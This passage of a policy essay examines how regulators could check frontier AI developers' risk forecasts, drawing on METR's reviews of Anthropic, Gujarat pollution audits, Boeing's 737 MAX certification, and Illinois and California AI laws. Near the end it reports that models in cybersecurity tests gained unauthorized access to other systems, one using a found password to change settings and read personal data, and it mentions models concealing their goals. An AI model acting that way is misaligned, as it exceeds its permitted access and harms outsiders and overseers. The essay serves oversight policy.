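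The researchers counted 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk (86 percent), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case.

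The 86 percent figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a problem. A measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that fixed a flaw without announcing it would count as not having responded. This kind of count could easily miss the private exchanges in METR's pilot review, where Anthropic corrected several problems before either document came out.

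An unrecorded fix, though, helps a regulator little more than no fix at all. Suppose a reviewer finds that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are easy to get around, and the developer then rates the risk as low. The rating may be reasonable if the developer has repaired the safeguards and far too optimistic if it hasn't. And if no harm follows and the developer won't say what it changed, no one can learn much about how accurate the reviewer's warning was.

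The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. A modest version would give a developer 30 days to answer each significant finding in writing by describing a fix, promising one by a certain date, or explaining why it thought the reviewer was wrong. A promised fix would be a forecast that the regulator could check, and the next reviewer could test the developer's explanation.

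### Capabilities that are harder to measure

All of these reviews depend on being able to measure what models can do, and METR reported on November 20 that this is becoming harder. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, gauges a task's difficulty by how long people need to do it, then finds the length of task that a model can complete. This worked well when the hardest tasks took people a few hours. The latest update from Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

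Estimated task times are weaker evidence than measured ones. If METR guessed that each long task would take 80 hours when it would really take 40, a model's measured horizon on those tasks would be twice its true length. With horizons doubling every four months, that error would look like four months of progress.

Tasks that call for judgement are also hard to score, because a computer can't mark them. METR's staff had to read the tests that AI models designed before they could conclude that none was useful. That takes experts' time, and experts may disagree. Models have also lagged on such tasks. Newsroom America reported that reinforcement learning, which has improved models at coding and mathematics, is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. A rapid rise in benchmark scores may therefore exaggerate how close a model is to automating research. The computer scientist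 Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests but said much more work was needed.

Researchers are also losing the comparison group that would show how fast people work without AI. In METR's experiment, software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. By February 2026, many more were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR (2026) said this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low, since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. It thought software developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

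Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind Anthropic's capability index. When a model already solves 97 of 100 tasks, even a much better one can solve only three more, and a few faulty questions can hide the difference. A regulator that wants to settle a forecast about models in 2028 now needs to commission tests that today's models mostly fail. It should also time people on those tests soon, while it can still find experts willing to do them without AI.

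## Who selects and pays the reviewer

As AI capabilities get harder to measure, a regulator has to rely more on reviewers' judgement, so it needs to know whether they are free to criticize the developer. METR criticized Anthropic in its reviews, but Anthropic had invited METR, decided what METR could see and could have refused to invite it back. The best evidence on how much such terms matter comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

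### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which sent a team three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke. The rules were strict on paper. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

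Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system produced very unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. An auditor who insisted on taking them would have charged more and reported worse results. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

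The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
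- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limits, but the back-checks found that about 56 percent were. Under the new system, that gap of 29 percentage points shrank by 23 points, or about 80 percent.

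The ordinary auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where an AI regulator might also expect to find slanted risk estimates. For soot and dust, 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The new system reduced this clustering but didn't end it. Under that system, 39 percent of the auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

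Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed what plants did only where they expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70 percent when a plant exceeded it tenfold.

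The experiment shows that the four changes worked together, but not how much random assignment contributed or whether a central pool would have worked alone, because no plant got one change without the others. Duflo and colleagues doubted that the changes would do much separately, since an auditor that nobody checks can take a higher fee and still misreport, and a reputation for leniency still benefits an auditor if the plant can replace it.

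The evidence that the accuracy bonus helped is weaker. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else may have changed that season. They could be more confident that the new system had not simply attracted more honest audit firms, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied.

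### Boeing's employees and the FAA

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for separate firms, whereas in American aviation, manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees, known as Authorized Representatives, confirm on its behalf that aircraft designs meet its rules.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes several warnings that never reached the FAA. In 2016 an Authorized Representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed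 to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA. In 2013, according to an internal email, a representative had agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee's staff acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share this result, but argued that there should have been one.

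Having the government employ the reviewers would not have solved every problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent thought safety concerns would not be addressed. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations.

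Defenders of delegation usually argue that the regulator lacks the expertise to do the work itself. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider could. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to take all the work back. This is a good argument for using the company's engineers, but it doesn't justify keeping their concerns inside the company. The representative who raised concerns in 2016 was using the expertise that delegation relies on.

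Congress kept delegation but changed its terms when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and assign advisers whom these employees can contact. Supervisors who interfere with the employees' work face civil penalties. An AI regulator short of experts could adopt similar terms. It could let a developer's staff run the tests, but approve each tester and require the company to pass on the testers' objections.

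### The terms of AI review

The table compares these arrangements with the two main American ones for AI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | How the reviewed company can replace or exclude the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | It hires another firm |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | It can't |
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing, with FAA approval under the 2020 law | Boeing | It assigns the employee to other work |
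| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, now with its trust's approval | METR's own funders | It stops giving access |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | It hires another auditor the following year |

METR says that it takes no payment from developers for its reviews, though they have given it free use of their models. It therefore wouldn't lose a fee by being critical, but a developer could cut off its access, which no law guarantees. A reviewer that expects this to happen after a harsh report has much the same incentive to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor that wants repeat business. METR's published reviews don't suggest that this has made it lenient, since it has disputed both the evidence and the wording that Anthropic used, but a regulator can't assume that every reviewer will risk losing access.

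Anthropic gave METR substantial access for its review of the February 2026 Risk Report. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR had no power to demand documents, so it had to trust that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

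Anthropic lets METR say whether redactions affected its conclusions. This is a small concession for a developer, and it lets readers distinguish a trivial cut from one that removes the basis of a finding. METR has gone further by reviewing the redactions in Anthropic's own reports. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's cuts against four criteria.

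OpenAI has also reviewed a METR evaluation before publication. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of the redactions had affected the evaluation's conclusions or tone. He considered such a review reasonable for a public document that was not meant as robust formal oversight. A regulator that wants formal oversight should therefore set a higher standard, most obviously by requiring that it receive the reviewer's text before the developer can change it.

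Anthropic has given up some control over the choice of reviewer. Since April 29, 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the reviewers the company selects, so managers can no longer pick whoever they expect to be most lenient without the trust's approval. But the trust has less influence than it would if it proposed the reviewers, and it is part of Anthropic's governance.

### Illinois's annual audits

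Starting January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work.

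Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models would count. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit, along with any conflicts of interest.

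Apart from those rules, the system resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. A developer that can't pay for a good result can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. The Act's audit provisions include no back-checks and no limit on how long an auditor can keep a client, although even Gujarat's ordinary system had such a limit. Illinois might still do better, because a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small environmental consultancy. Duflo and colleagues thought that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but added that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight.

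Illinois auditors will have better access than METR, because the Act entitles them to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. They will mainly check whether the developer complied with the Act and followed its own framework. A developer whose framework doesn't require it to give probabilities could pass every audit without giving any. But the section of the Act they check compliance with also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found a private estimate much more alarming than the published one would have grounds to report it.

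State officials might not see all of that report. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days, and it may redact trade secrets and security information. If the state's emergency management agency or attorney general asks for the report, the Act requires the developer to provide access "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to get them sometimes. Illinois could settle this by letting auditors send the full report directly to the state.

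### Evaluators inside the companies in Europe

The European AI Office is considering a closer form of review called embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get "employee-like access" to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a limited version of this. On November 27, 2026, the Office invited proposals for a January workshop on embedded evaluations.

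The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks advice on who should grade evaluators and how to judge experience that a confidentiality agreement prevents them from describing. It asks whether evaluators should see training data and internal logs and get advance notice of new training methods, and who should settle a dispute if they want to widen the inquiry. It also asks on what grounds a company could redact or delay a report, and for how long.

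The office's questions about independence concern cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator may not take a job with the company, and rotation of individual evaluators. The list, which the office says is not exhaustive, leaves out who would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator who spends a year among a company's staff will probably come to like some of them, so independent selection and pay seem more important for an embedded evaluator than for a visiting one.

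### Adapting the Gujarat system to AI

An AI regulator could copy Gujarat by keeping a list of qualified reviewers, drawing one at random for each developer, paying them from a common fund, and having a second team repeat some of the work. The money should be easy to raise. The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed requires each large developer to pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and a similar levy could pay for reviewers.

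Finding the reviewers would be harder. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that the technology trade group CCIA objected to the Illinois bill on the grounds that no credible independent audit ecosystem exists yet. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. If only two or three organizations were qualified, drawing one at random would add little randomness.

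But the number of people needed is small compared with the FAA's 10,000. METR used about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, to study one question at one company. Repeating that twice a year at five developers would take 275 person-weeks, the work of about six people. Full risk reports cover many more questions, so they might need several dozen people. Higher pay would help recruit them. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered for the better-paid system than it could use, though those firms already existed and knew how to do the work.

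Randomly assigned reviewers can also stay for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggested this for complex audits, where an auditor takes a long time to learn a client's business. A three-year assignment would give a reviewer time to learn an AI company's data without letting the company decide who stays.

Reviewers may also hope to work for the companies they review, and neither random assignment nor a central pool removes that temptation. People in this field move easily between organizations. Of the 18 people credited with writing or advising on Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. They were not reviewing those companies' models, but reviewers come from the same small group of people.

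A long ban on reviewers joining any developer would drive away the people a regulator most needs, including former employees who know where a company keeps its unfavorable results. A narrower ban would drive away fewer of them. A reviewer might have to wait a year before joining a company they had reviewed, with the fund paying part of their salary meanwhile, but could join any other developer at once. Reviewers would still have some incentive to please the industry as a whole. Back-checks would help reduce that incentive, because a reviewer caught slanting results would be less attractive to honest employers too.

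Developers' strongest objection to random assignment is that it could expose their secrets. A method that doubles the pace of research could be worth billions of dollars, and a developer might have to show it to a reviewer who spent the previous year working for a rival. The regulator could let developers reject a few names. If one of six qualified reviewers is lenient, a random draw gives a developer a one in six chance of getting that reviewer. Letting the developer reject two of the others first raises the chance to one in four, which is still far better for the regulator than letting the developer choose freely.

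The Illinois Act further protects developers by letting them require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy documents, take notes or remove anything. These limits would make back-checks difficult, because a second team could not see what the first had relied on. The regulator could require reviewers to leave their notes and data on the company's premises, in a sealed archive that only the back-checkers could open.

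Even with a full archive, back-checkers could repeat only part of an AI review. Pollution in a pipe has a true level that a second team can measure ten days later, and a second team could likewise recount a staff survey or rerun a test on a saved copy of the model. If the team repeated a random 20 percent of such checks, a reviewer who had slanted five of them would have about a two in three chance of getting caught. But the team could not measure whether "low" was the right word for the risk of catastrophe. A bonus for agreeing with the back-checkers on that question would reward reviewers for guessing the back-checkers' answer.

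For dated forecasts, the regulator could instead ask reviewers for their own probabilities and pay them by Brier score once the outcomes are known. Unlike a developer, a reviewer chosen at random and paid from a common fund loses nothing when a release is late, so even a modest bonus for accuracy could matter to it.

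## Penalties, protections and reports from employees

Even independent reviewers see only part of what happens inside a developer, so regulators also want companies to report their own failures. Whether a company does so depends mostly on how likely it thinks the regulator is to find out anyway. Regulators also need a way to prove that a false report was more than a mistake.

### When confession pays

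Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyzed the economics of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. If a regulator discovers an unreported violation with probability *q* and then imposes a fine of *F*, a company that stays silent expects to pay *qF*. The company does better to report itself whenever the fine for a reported violation is less than *qF*.

Suppose a law requires developers to monitor every AI agent they run, and one developer discovers that it left thousands unmonitored. The fine for an unreported lapse is $100 million, and the regulator has a 40 percent chance of discovering it, so staying silent costs $40 million on average. A $39 million fine for developers that report their own lapses is low enough to give them a reason to come forward. Deterrence barely weakens, because a developer tempted to skimp on monitoring still expects to pay about $40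 million. The regulator saves the cost of investigating, and the developer pays a certain fine instead of risking a larger one.

If the chance of discovery is only 10 percent, the regulator has to cut the fine for a reported lapse below $10 million, which makes it cheap for a developer to skimp on monitoring. If the regulator forgave reported lapses completely, a developer could skip the monitoring, report the lapse and pay no fine.

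A confession also has costs that the regulator doesn't set. Suppose any lapse that becomes known delays a release, at a cost of $50 million. With a 40 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is now 0.4 × $150 million (the $100 million fine plus the delay), or $60 million, so the developer reports only if the fine for a confessed lapse is below $10 million. With a 10 percent chance, silence costs $15 million and confession at least $50 million, so the developer stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. A waiver works only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. If the maximum fine were $1 million, as in California, the chance would have to be above 98 percent. A cover-up might cause a bigger scandal than an early admission, which would give developers more reason to report, but a waiver gives them little reason to confess if the regulator rarely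 discovers lapses.

California may be in that position. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state's law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments and doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has identified. The lack of such a requirement is bad for safety, but it gives developers less reason to hide the risks they find.

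### Polluters that turned themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered this kind of bargain since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and promptly fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

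Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the policy in several papers. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures such as inspections. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed voluntarily later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had already begun to inspect these facilities less, and the improvement suggests that this decision was justified.

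*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine which facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to do so. Surveillance and threats may have had opposite effects because a company under threat will promise whatever ends the threat, while a company that expects regular inspections has to keep its promise. The studies can't fully separate the effects of the policy from those of the kind of company that used it, since a new manager who cared about pollution might have both disclosed the old violations and cut pollution.

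Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the typical violation companies disclosed under the policy was relatively minor, and that many concerned missing paperwork. An AI regulator that offered leniency without inspecting anyone could expect many reports of minor problems, such as late forms, and very few of serious ones, such as escaped agents.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation has a separate reporting system for individuals. In 1975 the FAA asked pilots to report hazards and their own mistakes in return for some immunity. Pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began to collect the reports instead.

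Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, remove identifying details, and issue warnings about hazards. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, but the FAA can't use other reports to punish the people who filed them. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other in the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

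The system is good at finding hazards nobody had thought to count, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens. If pilots make 1,000 runway mistakes in a year and report 30 percent of them, NASA receives 300 reports. If they make 800 the next year and report half, it receives 400, even though there were fewer mistakes. The count gives only a minimum, so a regulator shouldn't use it to settle a developer's forecast. The regulator could instead have inspectors read the logs of a random sample of agent runs.

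A version for AI would need different protections. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose and is more afraid of the employer than of the regulator, so the immunity would have to protect the engineer's job. Removing names from reports would also conceal less, because there are only a handful of leading developers and a description of an unusual training method could identify the company and perhaps the team.

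### When a forecast is false

American securities law generally treats a forecast as false if the speaker didn't believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. A company hasn't lied merely because its forecast turned out wrong. But if a developer reports a 20 percent chance when its own staff have put it at 60 percent, and it has no reason to disagree with them, the forecast is false when the company makes it, whatever happens later.

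The leading case on statements of opinion concerned Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes. Omnicare told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court (2015) held that a company makes an untrue statement if it expresses an opinion it doesn't sincerely hold. It also held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A commentary on JD Supra gives the example of a company that says its contracts are legal after its lawyers have advised otherwise. One of the Court's concerns was that companies would otherwise escape liability by starting every sentence with "we believe".

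Anthropic's August risk report is a useful test of this standard, although the ruling concerned share offerings. The public version left out a remark in the private version that the speed-up from AI might exceed a factor of 2. Anthropic would probably still have a good defence, because it told the public that it had become less confident, and the Court also said that an opinion isn't misleading merely because the speaker leaves out a fact that points the other way.

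The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. On its face, the ban covers interviews and essays as well as official reports. It exempts statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so it doesn't protect a sincere but reckless forecast, or a defensible one that the company privately disbelieved.

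Fines in California and New York are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Legislators had cut it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York has the same maximum for a first violation. The EU can fine developers much more, up to 3 percent of turnover, including for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request, even through carelessness.

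### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic faced much larger penalties for what it wrote in its prospectus. Since 1995 American law has protected some company forecasts from lawsuits under a "safe harbour". *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars private investors from winning damages over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and warned of the important things that could make it wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the executive responsible knew it was false. But the safe harbour excludes initial public offerings and companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both exclusions applied to Anthropic's October filing.

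The company still had some protection under an older doctrine, described in Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), that covers forecasts made with enough warnings and no intent to deceive. Private companies can use it too. But investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a false or misleading statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they checked with reasonable care.

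Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a misleading statement made the shares fall 20 percent below the offer price, investors could claim up to about $16 billion, or 16,000 times California's maximum fine. They would probably recover less, because they would have to trace their shares to the offering and Anthropic could argue that the price fell for other reasons.

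With that much at stake, a company has good reason to warn investors about everything. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. The table compares some of what Anthropic told investors with its August Risk Report.

| Subject | Filings for investors | August Risk Report |
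|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals | Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" | Severe and pervasive hidden dangerous goals are "very unlikely" |
| Speed of AI research | In October, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models"; by November 10, expected models had met the threshold | The speed-up is significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |

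Both documents can be right, because the prospectus lists what could go wrong and the Risk Report gives the likelihood of it happening with particular models. But a warning in the prospectus also helps protect the company from investor lawsuits, and a reassuring Risk Report helps justify its decision to keep developing and releasing models.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had earlier raised the question of how the lawyers would handle such a risk after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly estimated it. None of the warnings that Nolan and Ortutay quote includes a probability. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly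 given a figure of 10 to 25 percent, so a reader could learn more about his beliefs from his public statements than from those warnings.

The filing was more specific about past incidents. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. An investigator with access to the logs could check every part of that account.

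A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over its warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data. The shareholders alleged that Facebook knew someone already had. Anthropic's November 2 statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold would have been misleading if the company had already concluded that it had met the threshold. No public evidence suggests this, and Anthropic disclosed its determination eight days before the registration took effect on November 18 (Financer, *Anthropic IPO*).

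Securities law is also a poor substitute for AI regulation because it compensates only investors. If a model harmed thousands of non-investors without affecting the share price, no shareholder would have a claim. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus describing the risks to everyone else.

### Keeping internal forecasts

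Both the Supreme Court's test and California's good-faith exception depend on what the company believed at the time, which outsiders rarely know. Choate's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Liability Under Section 11* explains that an investor who claims an opinion was misleading must identify particular facts about what the company knew or what it did to find out. Investors generally have to do this before a court will let them search the company's files.

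Dated internal forecasts would supply those facts. Suppose that in March a developer's planning team gives its next model a 55 percent chance of passing a hacking test, and in April the company tells the regulator 20 percent. The gap between the two forecasts is much better evidence about the company's honesty than whether the model passes. If the company had an innocent reason for the lower figure, such as a disappointing test result in late March, its records should show that too, so honest developers would also benefit from keeping them.

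When developers redact documents that California law requires them to publish, they must keep the redacted text for five years. This rule doesn't cover internal forecasts that were never in those documents. A better rule would make developers keep every forecast they used in a spending, security or release decision, with its date and author. On the day of each forecast, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The code would not reveal the forecast's contents, but the regulator could later use it to confirm that the company had not rewritten the forecast.

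Regulators could compare many of a developer's internal forecasts with the ones it reports, without waiting to see which come true. If the differences were innocent, the reported forecasts should be higher than the internal ones about as often as they are lower. The chance of at least 20 out of 25 being lower would then be about 1 in 500.

Employees of a large company will often disagree about AI risks, and the company could keep the more alarming forecasts from whoever signs the report. Under the securities safe harbour, an investor has to prove that an executive officer knew the forecast was false, which gives executives a reason not to ask what their employees expect. An AI regulator could address this by requiring the person who signs to confirm that they have read the internal forecasts and to explain any large difference between those and the reported one.

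### Employees who know

Records help only if someone checks them, and employees know which ones to check. If 20 people know that a company's report contradicts its internal forecast, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. In the monitoring example, waiving the fine persuades a company to report itself once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three, so a few potential whistleblowers could be enough to make the waiver effective. Colleagues with the same loyalties and stock in the same company won't decide independently, so the true chance would be lower than 64 percent.

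Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that covered employees include those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are probably the most likely to see a forecast. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

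Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the casualty and damage thresholds in the law's definition of catastrophic risk set too high a bar for employees. The thresholds are a serious problem for an engineer who has seen something alarming but can't say how many people it might hurt. They matter less for false forecasts, because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation. An employee with two contradictory documents would need reasonable cause to believe the company had misled people, but would not have to show that a disaster was likely. However, legislators removed outside contractors, who do some of the testing, from the protections.

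Europe protects more people. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected contractors and former employees, as well as current staff, who report AI Act violations. The SEC goes further and pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which might not compensate an AI researcher for a lost career.

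Employees who took part in the deception risk punishment themselves. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that leniency schemes for companies that report themselves often protect the employees involved too, while schemes for employees who come forward on their own are rare. An employee who expects the company's confession to protect everyone has little reason to report first. A regulator could make the company and its employees race to report by giving full leniency only to whoever reports first.

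### The risk of vaguer reports

Lawyers' obvious response to all this is to advise the company to say less. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that excluding initial public offerings from the safe harbour prevents nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections in those offerings. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, which are full of "could" and "may", fit that pattern.

Some weak evidence points the other way. In *Asher*, a federal appeals court made the safe harbour less certain by holding that investors might need to see a company's internal documents to judge whether its warnings were adequate. Some commentators feared that companies would publish fewer forecasts. In 2007 a lawyer at Paul, Weiss wrote that fears of the safe harbour's demise had not come true. This is one defence lawyer's impression, and it is more about whether the protection survived than about how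 many forecasts companies published.

People raised the same worry about SB 53 in the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought the penalty for false statements did more good than harm if the law also forced companies to make sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 may not meet that condition, because developers can satisfy its reporting rules without giving any probabilities.

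A regulator could reverse the incentive to be vague with a safe harbour that covers only specific forecasts. A developer would not be liable for a wrong forecast if it had given a probability, a date and a rule for settling the outcome, and if the probability was consistent with the internal forecasts on file. Words such as "low" would get no protection, so cautious lawyers would advise developers to give a number.

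The securities safe harbour would need changes to work for AI. It requires only one of its conditions to be met, so a company that gives adequate warnings can be protected even if an executive knew the forecast was false. An AI safe harbour should never cover a known falsehood. The securities law also imposes no duty to update a forecast, which would be a bad omission for AI, where a forecast can be out of date in six months. It does protect outside reviewers whom a company hires to assess its forecasts, and an AI version should too. The safe harbour mainly covers financial projections and managers' plans, but existing law lets the SEC add other kinds of estimate by rule, so it could start by adding dated forecasts of AI capability.

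Protection for the forecast wouldn't remove a developer's greatest fear, which is that if it writes down a 30 percent chance of a serious breach and the breach happens, the victims' lawyers will use the document to show that the company foresaw the harm. American aviation law offers a partial answer, because courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for forecasts filed with an AI regulator would encourage candour, but it would make it harder for injured people to prove their case, and a legislature might reasonably reject it for that reason.

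Managers could also stop writing estimates down and discuss them only in meetings. The regulator could respond by requiring a written internal forecast before each large training run and treating a missing one as a violation, much as bank regulators treat a missing risk estimate as a failed one. A company about to spend billions of dollars on a model has to form some view of what it will get for the money, so it would struggle to explain why it had no written forecast.
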